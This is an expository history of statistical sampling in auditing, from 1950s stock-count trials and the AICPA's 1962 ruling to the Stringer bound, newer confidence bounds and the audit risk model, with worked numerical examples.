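In a study of the 1954 stock, 6% of the lots were worth more than $500 each and made up 54.6% of the total value. The company therefore decided to count all of these and sample about a tenth of the others. In 1955 it combined the expensive lots with a random sample of 4,200 items from about 40,000, and the resulting total was within 0.8% of a full count. A 0.8% error would be about $37,000 on stock worth $4.6 million, its value in 1954.

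By 1956 the company was confident enough to do without the full count. Workers placed numbered slips on 20 lots at a time, then opened a sealed envelope containing two random numbers and counted the lots with those numbers. Because they did not know the numbers beforehand, they could not avoid the lots that were hard to count. Quality control staff then recounted 30 lots in each department and rejected the department's figures if they found too many discrepancies.

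The work took 16 hours, compared with five days in earlier years. In an earlier trial in two departments, sampling had reduced the hours from 1,347 to 719, but the cost only from $2,670 to $2,275. One accuracy check was weaker than the company thought. The company made two estimates, one from each of the two lots in every envelope, and took the difference between them as the largest error to expect, but two estimates can agree by chance and both be wrong. The comparisons with full counts from 1953 to 1955 are better evidence that the method worked.

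### Adapting the method to auditing

A factory can return a bad lot to its supplier, but an auditor who finds too many errors in a year's sales still has to work out how far the errors distort the accounts. Henry Hill, a practitioner writing in 1958, also pointed out that most statistical tables were unsuitable for auditors and that ledgers tend to contain a few very large items among many small ones.

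A group at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh worked on these problems. Its members included Robert Trueblood, a partner in the firm that became Touche Ross, and the academics William Cooper and Richard Cyert. In *Research and Practice in Statistical Applications to Accounting, Auditing, and Management Control*, Trueblood and Cooper (1955) reported on the group's progress and asked accountants for criticism. The group's studies went beyond auditing. EBSCO's *Statistical Applications in Accounting* describes one at a small steel company, where the group drew up control charts for investigating variations in performance every day.

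Trueblood and Cyert published a textbook in 1957 with worked examples from real accounting data. They preferred survey sampling, which estimates a quantity such as the total error in dollars, to acceptance sampling, which only determines whether to accept or reject a lot. They acknowledged that auditors still needed an explicit definition of an error. Stringer took a similar view of acceptance sampling and developed a plan for measuring errors in dollars. Haskins & Sells began using his plan in the early 1960s.

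### The fear for professional judgement

Many auditors worried that formulas would replace their judgement. Maurice Peloubet, a prominent practitioner who had advised the War Production Board, raised the question of statistical sampling in a 1949 article on auditing standards. Deming responded in an exchange of letters that the *Journal of Accountancy* published in March 1950. According to Toh, Deming told Peloubet, "The statistical method does not supplant judgments: it supplements judgment".

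Deming later illustrated his point with the frame, the list or other representation of the population from which a statistician draws a sample. *Uncertainties in Statistical Data and Their Relation to the Design and Management* (1961) argues that only knowledge of the subject, not statistical theory, can show whether a frame is good enough. A study of how businesses use typewriters may be useless if the frame leaves out small firms. Likewise, a sales ledger is useless as a frame for finding unrecorded sales.

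Cyert described his work with Trueblood in similar terms. He would ask the accountant what decisions depended on the data and how much an error of a given size would matter. The replies determined how precise the sample had to be.

Deming was right that these decisions remained with the auditor, but the practitioners were also right that they would lose some freedom. Under a statistical plan, an auditor may not stop after 30 clean invoices because the clerk seems competent, or replace an awkward invoice with one that is easier to find. That loss is hard to regret given what Bowles wrote about fees and moods.

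Sayad's better objection was that an auditor's opinion depends on many related tests, together with what the auditor knows about the business and its controls. William Cranstoun had similarly noted in 1948 that nobody could calculate a probability for two or more procedures combined. A sample of 59 approvals gives a precise answer to one narrow question, but in the 1950s auditors had no accepted way to combine that answer with their other evidence.

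### The institute's committee and its rulings

In November 1956, the American Institute of Accountants, which became the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants in 1957, formed a Committee on Statistical Sampling led by Trueblood. Nine of its eleven original members were practitioners, and the other two were the academics Vance and Howard Stettler.

Tucker and Lordi (1997), in *Early efforts of the U.S. public accounting profession*, found that the institute had legal concerns from the start. Some people doubted that an auditor could defend a traditional test check in court if a statistician challenged it. But an auditor who adopted only some of the statistician's methods might create a new legal hazard. The committee sought opinions from the institute's own lawyer and an outside adviser, and only after receiving them did it submit a statement on sampling to the institute's senior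 auditing committee. Tucker and Lordi conclude that these opinions played a key part in the profession's eventual acceptance of statistical sampling. The research also included case studies, a review of the mathematics and joint work with the American Statistical Association.

The institute published the committee's report in February 1962. Its main ruling was that statistical sampling "is permitted under generally accepted auditing standards". The committee added that statistical techniques could measure precision and reliability (the older word for confidence level), but that auditors had to use judgement to decide how much of either was enough, as they did with any other test. Deming had given Peloubet largely the same answer twelve years earlier.

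The senior committee was more cautious in *Statement on Auditing Procedure No. 33*, issued in December 1963. It said that an auditor "might consider using" statistical techniques, which had been "advantageous in certain instances" and provided measurements that "may not otherwise be available". This wording understates the difference from test checks, which never yield such measurements. Stringer, who had spent years promoting the method, suspected that the senior committee was less enthusiastic and less well informed than the sampling committee. He still counted the statement as progress because it carried more authority. American standards still leave the choice open, and PCAOB rules allow both statistical and nonstatistical sampling.

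### Why the profession accepted it

Tucker and Lordi attribute the institute's interest to growing dissatisfaction with traditional tests and to the benefits of statistical sampling in industry and other professions. Large companies had also begun to use sampling in their own accounting, which made the question more urgent. Tucker and Lordi credit the leadership of Trueblood, Stringer and Oscar Gellein, Stringer's mentor at Haskins & Sells, and think adoption would have taken much longer without them.

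The dissatisfaction was justified. Stringer gave auditors at his firm the same case and asked them to choose sample sizes. He recalled that the partners "were shocked and dismayed at the disparity". When one auditor tests far more invoices than another on identical facts, the difference comes from the auditors, not the risk. The argument that statistical sampling saves work is less convincing. Honeywell had been counting everything before its two-department trial, which saved nearly half the hours but only 15% of the cost. An auditor who already tested only a small block of invoices had much less work to save and might even have to do more.

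Michael Power holds that statistical sampling lent scientific authority to existing tests. Toh reports that Power also saw its promise of objectivity as a promise that auditors could defend their work. Writing from the period supports this second point. In 1951 both Bowles and Carter recommended random sampling as a method an auditor could justify if challenged. In their textbook, Trueblood and Cyert imagined a statistician showing in court that an auditor's conclusions were mathematically unjustified. The institute's decision to seek legal advice also supports Power's point.

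But statistical sampling could also make an auditor easier to attack. If an auditor wrote down a tolerable rate of 5%, calculated an upper limit of 7.8% and relied on the control anyway, the other side could use that record as strong evidence, whereas a vague test check left no such record. Firms therefore had a reason to hesitate even if they found the mathematics persuasive. Toh reports that the expected advantage in court did not materialise.

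In a 1993 study that Toh also discusses, the accounting researchers Carpenter and Dirsmith interpret sampling partly as a way for the profession to change and control its own specialised knowledge. The 1962 report fits this view because it brought statistics into auditing while reserving the important decisions for auditors. But its wording is weak evidence of such a motive, because no formula can determine how many missing approvals are too many, and writers who cared only about the mathematics would have said much the same.

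Toh cites research showing that statistical sampling was concentrated in the larger firms and did not gain ground until the 1980s. Firms would probably have adopted it sooner if it had been both better and clearly cheaper. The institute's leaders had reasons to approve it in 1962 that an ordinary practitioner did not share, since they had to defend the whole profession's methods if a statistician attacked them. A practitioner with a small client had to learn unfamiliar mathematics and might end up testing more invoices for the same fee.

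## Sampling by monetary value since 1962

Firms that adopted statistical sampling still had to express the errors they found as an amount of money. Trueblood and Cyert had recommended survey methods for this, but those methods often failed on company ledgers.

### Why survey estimates fail on accounts

The simplest survey method, mean-per-unit estimation, does not use the recorded values. The auditor works out the correct amount of each sampled item, averages these amounts, and multiplies the average by the number of items in the population. If 100 correctly recorded invoices average £1,050 and the population has 10,000 invoices, the estimated total is £10.5 million. Another 100 correctly recorded invoices might average £900 and give £9 million, because some customers order more than others. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, by a panel of the US National Academies, quotes Stringer's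 1963 objection that, for an auditor, "all samples which include no errors should result in identical evaluations".

Difference estimation meets that objection. The auditor averages the misstatements in the sample, counting each correct item as zero, and projects that average to the population. The auditor then calculates a margin of error from how much the misstatements vary within the sample, assuming that the averages of repeated samples would follow the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. If they do, a margin of two standard errors on either side of the projection should include the true figure 95.4% of the time.

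The assumption fails when errors are rare. Suppose 0.5% of items are wrong. A random sample of 100 has a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of containing none of them. Every misstatement in such a sample is zero, so the sample shows no variation and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, which is wrong because the true misstatement is not zero. An interval meant to contain the true misstatement 95.4% of the time therefore contains it at most 39% of the time. Samples that contain an error often do little better. If most errors are small and a few are large, a typical sample includes only small ones, which makes both the estimate and its margin too low.

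John Neter, whose advice the *Journal of Accountancy* had sought in 1949, measured the problem with James Loebbecke in a study published in 1975. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and Touche Ross paid for it. Neter and Loebbecke built four populations from real audit data, each with 30% of its items wrong, and then removed errors at random to create versions with lower error rates. They drew 600 samples of 100 items from each version and counted how often the interval included the true figure. For difference estimation, which should have scored 95.4% throughout, the results were:

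| Share of items wrong | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 | Population 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30.5% | 31.2% | 23.3% | 21.2% |
| 1% | 37.3% | 41.8% | 36.8% | 30.0% |
| 5% | 96.8% | 82.3% | 73.7% | 58.2% |
| 10% | 94.0% | 97.2% | 80.3% | 62.0% |
| 30% | 96.3% | 95.5% | 90.8% | 74.8% |

In the fourth population, where the errors were overstatements, the intervals were unreliable even when almost a third of the items were wrong. When they missed the true overstatement, it was nearly always above the upper limit, which is dangerous because the auditor would underestimate the misstatement. Mean-per-unit intervals did better, including the true figure 82% to 94% of the time, but only because they were so wide. The typical error of the estimate was 18% to 36% of the balance, too large to help an auditor looking for a misstatement of 4%.

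Low error rates are common in practice. In a 1981 study of 55 sets of receivables, the median share of items with errors was 2.4%, and those sets had more errors than usual. The upper limit becomes more reliable only slowly as samples get larger. In simulations by Peter Frost and Hirokuni Tamura with 1% of items overstated, the true misstatement exceeded the upper limit in 48.5% of samples of 100 and 14.4% of samples of 800, compared with the intended 2.5%.

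Two Canadian specialists, Anderson and Leslie, complained that Neter and Loebbecke had left out the method auditors should have been using. According to *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing*, they argued that sampling by dollars, with an upper limit devised by Stringer, suited almost every audit.

### How Stringer built his plan

Stoker (1971), in *Using statistics in auditing*, described the plan's origins to a meeting of internal auditors in Salt Lake City, where he worked for Haskins & Sells. Stringer began in the autumn of 1958 by comparing existing sampling plans with what auditors needed, and decided that none was good enough. The firm then hired Frederick Stephan, a sampling expert at Princeton University, to work with him.

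Tucker (1994) records that Stringer's research also included a behavioural laboratory experiment. This was probably the exercise in which he gave colleagues the same case and got back widely different sample sizes. The AICPA had obtained similar results from eight accountants at different firms. Given identical facts about an imaginary company, one would have tested 20% of one month's sales invoices and another all the invoices for two months. Their proposals for counting stock ranged from 5% to 60% of its value. A formula for sample size would remove this variation, provided the auditors agreed on its inputs.

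Haskins & Sells tried the plan on real audits for two years while three sets of reviewers examined it. The firm's lawyers reviewed it first, and then a second statistician, who had little experience of accounting, checked the mathematics. Finally, five partners who ran local offices and had no special mathematical training reviewed it from the users' point of view. The firm adopted the plan in 1962. A. van Heerden had published a similar procedure in 1961, but American accountants were slow to hear of it.

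Stoker said that by 1971 his office used statistical sampling on virtually every audit, whatever the size of the client, and often saved a lot of time. He was promoting his firm's product and gave no figures. He thought the greatest benefit was that junior staff now had to define the population and decide what kind of misstatement they were looking for before they drew a sample. This claim is easier to believe because it concerns a change in how people worked.

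### Selecting pounds instead of invoices

Stringer's plan treats each dollar in a ledger as a separate item with the same chance of selection. If a selected dollar belongs to an invoice, the auditor examines the whole invoice. Auditors call this dollar-unit or monetary-unit sampling. It makes an invoice for £10,000 a hundred times more likely to be selected than one for £100, which addressed a complaint Stoker often heard, that random selection wastes effort on trivial items.

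Under this method, the sample size depends on how much misstatement the auditor can tolerate. The FRC tested the tools of seven large British firms on the same case, a population of £31.5 million with a tolerable misstatement of £1.2 million. The case put the balance in the highest risk category and allowed no credit for evidence from other tests.

At that limit, 3.81% of the pounds would be false. The shortcut from attribute sampling, 3 divided by the tolerable rate, gives the sample size for 95% confidence:

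*n* = 3.0 × £31.5 million / £1.2 million = 78.75

or 79 items. The firms' tools gave between 71 and 79. A sample of 71 corresponds to about 93% confidence, so the firms differed very little, as one would expect when most of them had taken their methods from the same AICPA guide.

Suppose the £31.5 million is what customers owe a large furniture maker. To select the items, the auditor divides the total by 79, which gives a sampling interval of £398,734, and chooses a random starting point within the first interval, say the 150,000th pound. The auditor then lists the balances with a running total and picks the customer who owes that pound, followed by the customer who owes each 398,734th pound after it.

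| Customer | Balance | Running total | Selected pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £90,000 | £90,000 | |
| B (the hotel) | £12,000 | £102,000 | |
| C | £210,000 | £312,000 | 150,000th |
| D | £65,000 | £377,000 | |
| E | £180,000 | £557,000 | 548,734th |
| F | £40,000 | £597,000 | |

The hotel's £12,000 balance has a 3% chance of selection (12,000 / 398,734), while customer C's has a 53% chance. Any balance at least as large as the interval is certain to contain a selected pound, so the auditor treats it as a key item. No customer in this example owes that much.

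Auditors can also pick one random pound within each interval (cell selection) or draw all 79 pounds at random from the whole population. Horgan tested these options on two real accounting populations in *A Comparison of Lahiri and Sieve Sampling with Traditional MUS Methods*. When the populations contained large items, the upper limits varied less from sample to sample with fixed intervals and cells than with fully random draws. One reason is that fully random draws can select the same large balance several times.

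### From taints to an upper limit

The auditor now checks the invoices and asks each selected customer to confirm how much it owes. Suppose 78 balances are correct but customer C, recorded as owing £210,000, owes only £168,000. The balance is overstated by £42,000, which is 20% of the recorded value. Auditors call this percentage the taint.

Customer C's selected pound represents a whole interval of £398,734, so the auditor applies the 20% taint to that amount and projects a misstatement of £79,747. This is the auditor's best estimate of the total misstatement, but the true figure could be much higher because a sample of 79 pounds can easily miss other errors.

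Stringer's upper limit, known as the Stringer bound, adds an allowance for errors that the sample missed. Let *Y* be the recorded total, *n* the sample size and *m* the number of overstated items. The auditor sorts the taints from largest to smallest and labels them *z*₁ to *zₘ*. The bound is

*U* = (*Y* / *n*) × [*F*₀ + (*F*₁ − *F*₀)*z*₁ + (*F*₂ − *F*₁)*z*₂ + … + (*Fₘ* − *Fₘ*₋₁)*zₘ*]

Each *F* is a factor from the Poisson distribution, which closely approximates the exact binomial calculation when errors are rare. At 95% confidence, *F*₀ is the average number of errors per sample that would leave only 5% of samples with no errors, and *F*₁ is the average that would leave only 5% with one or none. *F*₀ is 2.996 (the 3.0 used earlier), *F*₁ is 4.744 and *F*₂ is 6.296.

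With a single taint of 20%,

*U* = £398,734 × [2.996 + (4.744 − 2.996) × 0.20] = about £1.33 million

This limit is above the tolerable £1.2 million, so the auditor cannot accept the balance on this evidence. Correcting customer C's account removes only £42,000 and leaves the limit at about £1.29 million. The auditor can do more work or ask the company to look for similar errors. An initial sample of 88 would have been just large enough to allow for one taint of this size.

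The formula follows from applying the attribute sampling of the 1950s separately to each of the 100 pennies in a recorded pound. A 20% taint means that the first 20 pennies of customer C's selected pound are false and the other 80 are genuine. For each of the first 20 pennies, the auditor has seen one error in 79 pounds, which gives an upper limit of 6.0% (4.744 / 79). For each of the other 80, the auditor has seen no errors, and the limit is 3.8%. The average over all 100 pennies is 4.2%, which on £31.5 million is again about £1.33 million.

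### Understatements and missing items

The method is designed to catch overstatements. If the ledger shows that a customer owes £100 when the true figure is £100,000, the chance of selecting that balance is 100 in 398,734, or about one in 4,000, even though the misstatement is more than twice as large as customer C's. Balances recorded as zero and unrecorded sales have no pounds to select. The Stringer bound also assumes that no item is overstated by more than its recorded value and that none is understated.

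This matters more for debts than for receivables, because companies tend to leave debts out. For unrecorded sales, Stoker recommended sampling from shipping records or customers' orders instead of the ledger. He argued that invented sales needed no separate sample, because double-entry bookkeeping gives every recorded sale a matching entry in cash or receivables, which the auditor tests anyway. His reasoning is sound only if those tests work. At McKesson & Robbins, every false sale had a matching receivable, but the auditors did not write to the customers to confirm what they owed.

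### The cost of caution

In the example, the best estimate of the misstatement is £80,000, while the upper limit is £1.33 million. The limit would have been almost £1.2 million even if all 79 sampled balances had been correct, because the calculation assumes that any misstated balance the sample missed could be entirely fictitious. If the auditor knew that no customer's balance was overstated by more than 20%, a sample with no errors would give a limit of only £239,000.

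Auditors rarely know this. The National Academies panel found that receivables often include balances with a taint of 100%, for example when a customer has paid in full and the company has not recorded the payment. Allowing for such items is reasonable, but it leads to many false alarms. With a sample of 79, a single taint above 0.8% pushes the limit past £1.2 million. If 0.5% of the pounds are entirely false, the real misstatement is £157,500, about an eighth of what the auditor can tolerate. A sample of 79 will still include at least one false pound, and so fail, about a third of the time. The company then pays for more testing, or for a correction it may not need.

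From the 1970s onwards, statisticians looked for smaller upper limits that were still reliable. Stephen Fienberg, Neter and Robert Leitch proposed the multinomial bound in 1977. They sorted taints into classes from 0% to 100% and looked for the most misstated population that could plausibly have produced the sample. In the panel's example of 100 items with one taint of 25%, the multinomial bound is 2.99% of the recorded total, compared with 3.38% for the Stringer bound. But the calculation grew so fast with each extra error that the researchers, using a mainframe computer, stopped at seven. To make it manageable, they had replaced their original method with a simpler one. Learned-Miller (2025) points out in *On the admissibility of bounds on the mean* that they gave no argument that the simpler version keeps the stated confidence level.

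Other researchers used Bayesian methods, which combine the sample with the auditor's prior beliefs about errors. David Cox and Joyce Snell published one in 1979. In the panel's example, the auditor starts with the belief that about 10% of pounds contain an error and that the average taint is 40%. After 100 items without errors, the method gives an upper limit of 1.18% of the recorded total, while the Stringer bound gives 2.95%. The difference comes from the prior beliefs, since the sample is the same. Neter and James Godfrey found that cautious beliefs could make the Cox and Snell limit both reliable and lower than Stringer's in their test populations. They also found that the limit remained sensitive to those beliefs in samples of 500, which is more than auditors normally draw. This sensitivity matters because an auditor who wants to finish early has an incentive to assume that errors are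 small.

Tax inspectors, by contrast, need a reliable lower limit on the error. The US Internal Revenue Service samples a company's expenses to estimate how much the company has wrongly deducted, and it wants to avoid demanding too much tax. The panel said researchers had largely neglected lower limits.

### The missing proof

Haskins & Sells used the Stringer bound for decades without a general proof that it works. The division into pennies shows why a proof is difficult. Each of the 100 limits is right at least 95% of the time, but different limits can be wrong on different occasions, so their average is not guaranteed to be right that often.

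The evidence for the bound came mainly from simulations on Neter and Loebbecke's populations and on many artificial ones, in which the bound held at least as often as its stated confidence level required. This is good evidence for similar populations, but the bound could still fail on some other pattern of errors. The panel reported in the late 1980s that this question was still open, and that nobody had given a satisfactory intuitive explanation of the formula.

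Pap and van Zuijlen describe a partial answer: as the sample size approaches infinity, the Stringer bound is conservative at confidence levels of 50% and above but gives less than the stated confidence at levels below 50%. These lower levels matter in auditing because the FRC found that British firms require only 33% to 50% confidence for low-risk balances. A firm that used the bound at 40% could not assume that the result was conservative.

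No general proof for ordinary sample sizes appears to have followed. There is, however, now a proof for a rival limit based on an idea of the statistician Norbert Gaffke, which Learned-Miller and Philip Thomas developed in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019). *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers* (2026) sets out the calculation. For an audit sample, it runs as follows:

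1. Sort the *n* taints from smallest to largest and add one imaginary taint of 100% at the end.
2. Draw *n* random numbers between 0 and 1. They cut the line from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 pieces.
3. Multiply each taint by the length of the corresponding piece, in order, and add up the results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The figure that 95% of the results do not exceed is the upper limit for the average taint.

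If every item is correct, only the imaginary taint contributes, and the new limit equals the exact binomial limit. For the sample with one 20% taint, the new limit is about £1.26 million, compared with a Stringer bound of £1.33 million, or £1.31 million if exact binomial limits replace the Poisson factors. Even with the lower limit, the auditor would have to reject the balance.

Learned-Miller and Thomas conjectured in 2019 that their limit was reliable for every population and sample size, and Nikos Vlassis and Thomas proved it in 2026. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) adds that in large samples the interval becomes as narrow as one based on the normal distribution, without that method's failures in small samples. By November, *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) had provided free software for calculating it. The proof may also help show that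 Stringer's formula is reliable, because a limit that is never lower than a reliable one is also reliable. It would be enough to show that the Stringer bound never falls below Gaffke's at the confidence levels that auditors use.

Learned-Miller proved that, except in trivial cases, no reliable method gives the best limit for every possible sample. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) proves that Gaffke's method gives the best limit among methods that rank samples in the same order from least to most misstated. Auditors have to choose a method before seeing the results, because calculating several limits and reporting the lowest would make the stated confidence level false.

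### Testing as a bet

All of these limits assume that the auditor fixes the sample size in advance and does not extend the sample after finding an error. Hendriks (2021), in *Test Martingales for bounded random variables*, applied test martingales to auditing. These allow an auditor to check the result after every item and decide whether to continue.

Hendriks explains the method as a gambling game. The auditor starts with £1 and bets against the hypothesis that the misstatement is at least the tolerable share μ of the population. Before each draw, the auditor stakes a fraction *c* of the money. If the item then turns out to have a taint of *t*, the auditor's money is multiplied by

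(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *t*) / (1 − μ)

If the misstatement is at least μ, the bets break even or lose money on average, and the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most one in 20. An auditor who reaches £20 can therefore reject the hypothesis with 95% confidence, however many times they have checked the running total.

In the FRC's case, μ is 3.81%. If the auditor stakes all the money on each item, every correct item increases it by about 4%, and 78 correct items bring it to £20. One taint of 20% raises the required number to 83. But the auditor would lose all the money on a single completely false item, and no further testing could recover it. Staking 60% is safer because the auditor then loses only 60% of the money on a false item and can win it back with about 39 more correct items, but a clean sample has to contain 128 items.

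Hendriks compared the betting method with the AICPA's table, which gives a sample of 162 items for a tolerable misstatement of 5% and an expected one of 2%. If the misstatement is in fact 2%, the auditor will accept the balance only about half the time, and the table gives no rule for what to do otherwise. With a stake of 60%, the betting method always led to acceptance eventually. It took an average of 167 items when a tenth of the pounds had a taint of 20%, and 246 when 2% of the pounds were entirely false. In the second case the number varied widely between trials, which makes it hard for a firm to agree a fee or a deadline.

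*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) extends the approach to samples in which no item is drawn twice. Its running limits use what the auditor already knows for certain. If the auditor has examined £20 million of a £31.5 million population and found £100,000 of overstatements, the total overstatement must be between £100,000 and £11.6 million. As the unexamined part shrinks, these two limits converge on the true figure.

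The betting method still draws items in proportion to their recorded value. Hendriks acknowledges that it offers no solution for items missing from the records or recorded at zero.

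## The audit risk model and sampling in practice since 1964

The calculations so far treat a sample as the auditor's only evidence. But an auditor who writes to the furniture maker's customers may already have tested its credit approvals and compared its sales with last year's. Sayad and Cranstoun had objected that nobody could calculate a probability for several procedures together. In July 1964 the AICPA's Committee on Statistical Sampling proposed a way to take the other evidence into account.

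### From the 1964 report to Stringer's table

Stringer later recounted the disagreements behind the report. Auditors were unsure how to choose a sample's precision (the size of misstatement it should be able to rule out) and confidence level, and whether a company's controls should affect either. The committee linked precision to materiality and confidence to the auditor's other support for the opinion, and recommended a lower confidence level where the auditor relied more on controls.

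The committee reasoned that a clean opinion is wrong only if a material error arises in the company's accounting and the auditor then misses it. Good controls reduce the risk of an error, and audit tests reduce the risk of missing it.

The 1964 report gave no figures for this trade-off, but Stringer set some out in a table in 1972. An auditor can miss an error only if there is one, so Stringer multiplied the risk that an error occurs by the risk that the auditor misses it. He used X for the unknown risk that material errors would arise without good controls, and aimed for a combined risk of 0.05X.

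If the auditor places no reliance on controls, the full risk X remains. The sampling risk *s* must satisfy X × *s* = 0.05X, so *s* is 5% and the sample needs 95% confidence. If the auditor expects the controls to eliminate half the risk, 0.50X remains. Then 0.50X × *s* = 0.05X, so *s* is 10% and 90% confidence is enough.

| Reliance on controls | Risk that remains | Confidence needed from sampling | Items to test |
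|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00X | 95% | 79 |
| 50% | 0.50X | 90% | 61 |
| 75% | 0.25X | 80% | 43 |
| 80% | 0.20X | 75% | 37 |
| 85% | 0.15X | 67% | 29 |
| 90% | 0.10X | 50% | 19 |

The last column, which is not Stringer's own, applies his confidence levels to the FRC's test case, a £31.5 million population with a tolerable misstatement of £1.2 million, and assumes that the auditor finds no misstatements. Each halving of the remaining risk reduces the sample by 18 items. Moderate reliance on controls therefore reduces the sample by only about a quarter. Reliance of 90% reduces it by three-quarters, but the remaining sample has only a 50% chance of revealing a misstatement at the tolerable limit.

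Stringer rejected complete reliance on controls because people get tired, make careless mistakes and collude. In *Conceptual Aspects of Internal Control Evaluation* (1970), he had also warned that controls may not work against the managers who run them. An auditor can rarely judge how likely such behaviour is at one company, so Stringer wanted the profession to set a common limit on reliance. The draft standard he was describing did not yet contain one. Some members of the drafting committee thought a long discussion of statistics would look odd in a standard that left the use of statistics optional, and the committee moved the material to appendices.

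### The formula in SAS 39 and SAS 47

*Audit sampling* (1981), the AICPA's Statement on Auditing Standards No. 39 (SAS 39), included a version of the product rule in an appendix. This version multiplied the risks that the company's controls, the auditor's analytical procedures and the test of details would each miss a material misstatement. In an analytical procedure, the auditor compares a recorded figure, such as a landlord's rental income, with an expected one, such as the number of flats multiplied by the average rent.

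SAS 39 left out Stringer's X, in effect assuming that every balance would contain a material misstatement if the company had no controls. The AICPA called this conservative. Two years later it added the missing factor in SAS 47, AICPA's *Audit risk and materiality in conducting an audit* (1983). The result is the audit risk model:

Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement would arise if there were no controls. The PCAOB's *Audit Risk and Materiality in Conducting an Audit*, a later text of SAS 47, says this risk is higher for complex calculations than for simple ones, and higher for cash than for a heap of coal because cash is easier to steal. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct the misstatement. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor then misses it. The auditor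 cannot influence inherent or control risk, but can reduce detection risk by doing more or better work.

For planning a sample, the PCAOB still gives a version of the formula that splits detection risk into the risk for analytical procedures and the risk for the test of details. In one of its examples, the auditor wants an audit risk of 5%, sets inherent risk at the maximum of 100%, and puts control risk at 50% and the risk for analytical procedures at 30%. The allowable risk for the test of details is then

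0.05 / (1.00 × 0.50 × 0.30) = 33%

The sample needs 67% confidence, which in the FRC's case means 29 items instead of 79.

### Where the numbers come from

Only the sampling risk in this calculation comes from statistics. The auditor estimates the other figures by judgement, and SAS 47 allowed auditors to describe them on a range from minimum to maximum instead of as percentages. Stringer agreed with critics that nobody could measure these judgements precisely. But he argued that estimating the parts separately, and measuring those that could be measured, was still more rational than guessing at the whole.

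His reply is persuasive because the formula reduces the effect of disagreements about risk. Suppose two auditors want an audit risk of 5%, set inherent risk at the maximum and do no analytical procedures, but one puts control risk at 30% and the other at 60%. In the FRC's case, the first would test 48 items and the second 66. The AICPA's eight accountants disagreed much more than this over how much stock to count.

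But the formula can also imply that no sample is needed. With an inherent risk of 25%, a control risk of 30% and a 40% risk for analytical procedures, the product is 3%, so an auditor aiming for an audit risk of 3% would need no test of details. SAS 47 did not allow auditors to rely on inherent and control risk alone, but that restriction doesn't rule out this case because the auditor has also done analytical procedures.

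### The risk that remains after a clean audit

The product in the audit risk model is the chance, assessed before the audit begins, that the accounts contain a material misstatement and nobody detects it. Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, argued that an auditor about to sign an opinion needs instead the chance that the accounts contain a material misstatement given that nobody has detected one. Leslie worked at the Canadian firm Clarkson Gordon and sat on the AICPA's task force on the subject.

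His example is easiest to follow with 10,000 imaginary audits. Inherent risk is 75%, so 7,500 of the companies have a material misstatement. Controls miss 30% of these misstatements, leaving 2,250. Analytical procedures miss 40% of those, leaving 900, and tests of details miss 25% of the rest, leaving 225. The audit risk model therefore gives 225 in 10,000, or 2.25%. But if the auditor knows that no misstatement was found at any stage, the company is either one of these 225 or one of the 2,500 that never had one. The chance that its accounts are materially misstated is then 225 / 2,725, or 8.3%.

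The gap widens as inherent risk rises. At an inherent risk of 25% the two figures are close (0.75% and 1.0%), but at 90% they are 2.7% and 21%. In Leslie's example, bringing the risk after a clean audit down to 3% would take a sample of 65 items in the FRC's case, while the SAS 47 formula would allow 29. A Canadian study group had already recommended Leslie's version of the calculation. Some members of the AICPA task force worried that firms competing on price would use low estimates of inherent risk as an excuse to do less work.

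Leslie's 8.3% assumes the auditor knows that the company's own controls caught nothing. In the example, controls caught misstatements at 5,250 companies. If those companies corrected their accounts without the auditor knowing, the 225 misstated sets of accounts would be among 7,975 that looked clean, a risk of 2.8%. His objection therefore matters most when inherent risk is high and the auditor has looked closely at what the controls found.

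### When the safeguards fail together

Multiplying the risks is correct only if each one is the chance of missing a misstatement that has already got past the earlier safeguards. The PCAOB defines them this way, but calls them "independent risks" when it introduces its table of examples. If auditors take "independent" literally and use average failure rates, the product can be far too low.

Suppose controls fail to stop a material misstatement 30% of the time, and audit tests miss one 30% of the time. If the failures are independent, both happen 9% of the time. Now suppose that a fifth of the misstatements are the work of dishonest managers who override controls and forge documents, so that controls and tests each fail 90% of the time. For the other four-fifths, each fails 15% of the time. The averages are still 30%, but both safeguards now fail in 18% of cases:

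0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.18

At McKesson & Robbins, the same brothers defeated both safeguards.

Experiments suggest that auditors know the risks are connected. William Messier found a significant positive correlation between auditors' assessments of inherent risk and control risk. In *The Audit Risk Model*, Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler (2000) asked experienced auditors to assess each component in turn and tested whether earlier assessments helped to predict later ones. They concluded that auditors could combine the risks well enough to plan their tests, and need not always set inherent risk at the maximum as a precaution. However, a correlation cannot show whether the auditors adjusted by the right amount. In the example above, auditors would have to raise the risk for their own tests from 30% to 60% if they assumed the controls had failed.

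### Why standards accept non-statistical samples

Neither the 1964 report nor SAS 39 required auditors to use statistics. A sample is non-statistical if the auditor does not select items at random or does not use probability theory to evaluate the results. The PCAOB, which took over the text of SAS 39, accepts that statistical sampling lets auditors measure sampling risk, but it lets them weigh that benefit against the cost of training staff, designing the samples and selecting the items. Auditors examine a selected invoice in the same way whether or not the sample is statistical.

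Under the standard, a proper non-statistical sample should ordinarily be at least about as large as an efficient statistical one. This limits how much work an auditor can save by avoiding statistics, and the firm still needs the statistical calculation to know what size to match.

The greater difference is in how auditors choose the items. For tests of details, the PCAOB accepts haphazard selection, in which auditors pick items without a system while trying to avoid bias. This is sometimes the only practical method. For example, an auditor who picks boxes off warehouse shelves to check whether they appear in the stock records has no numbered list of boxes to draw from. But a spreadsheet can draw a random sample of computerized invoices in moments, so cost is a weak reason for selecting them haphazardly.

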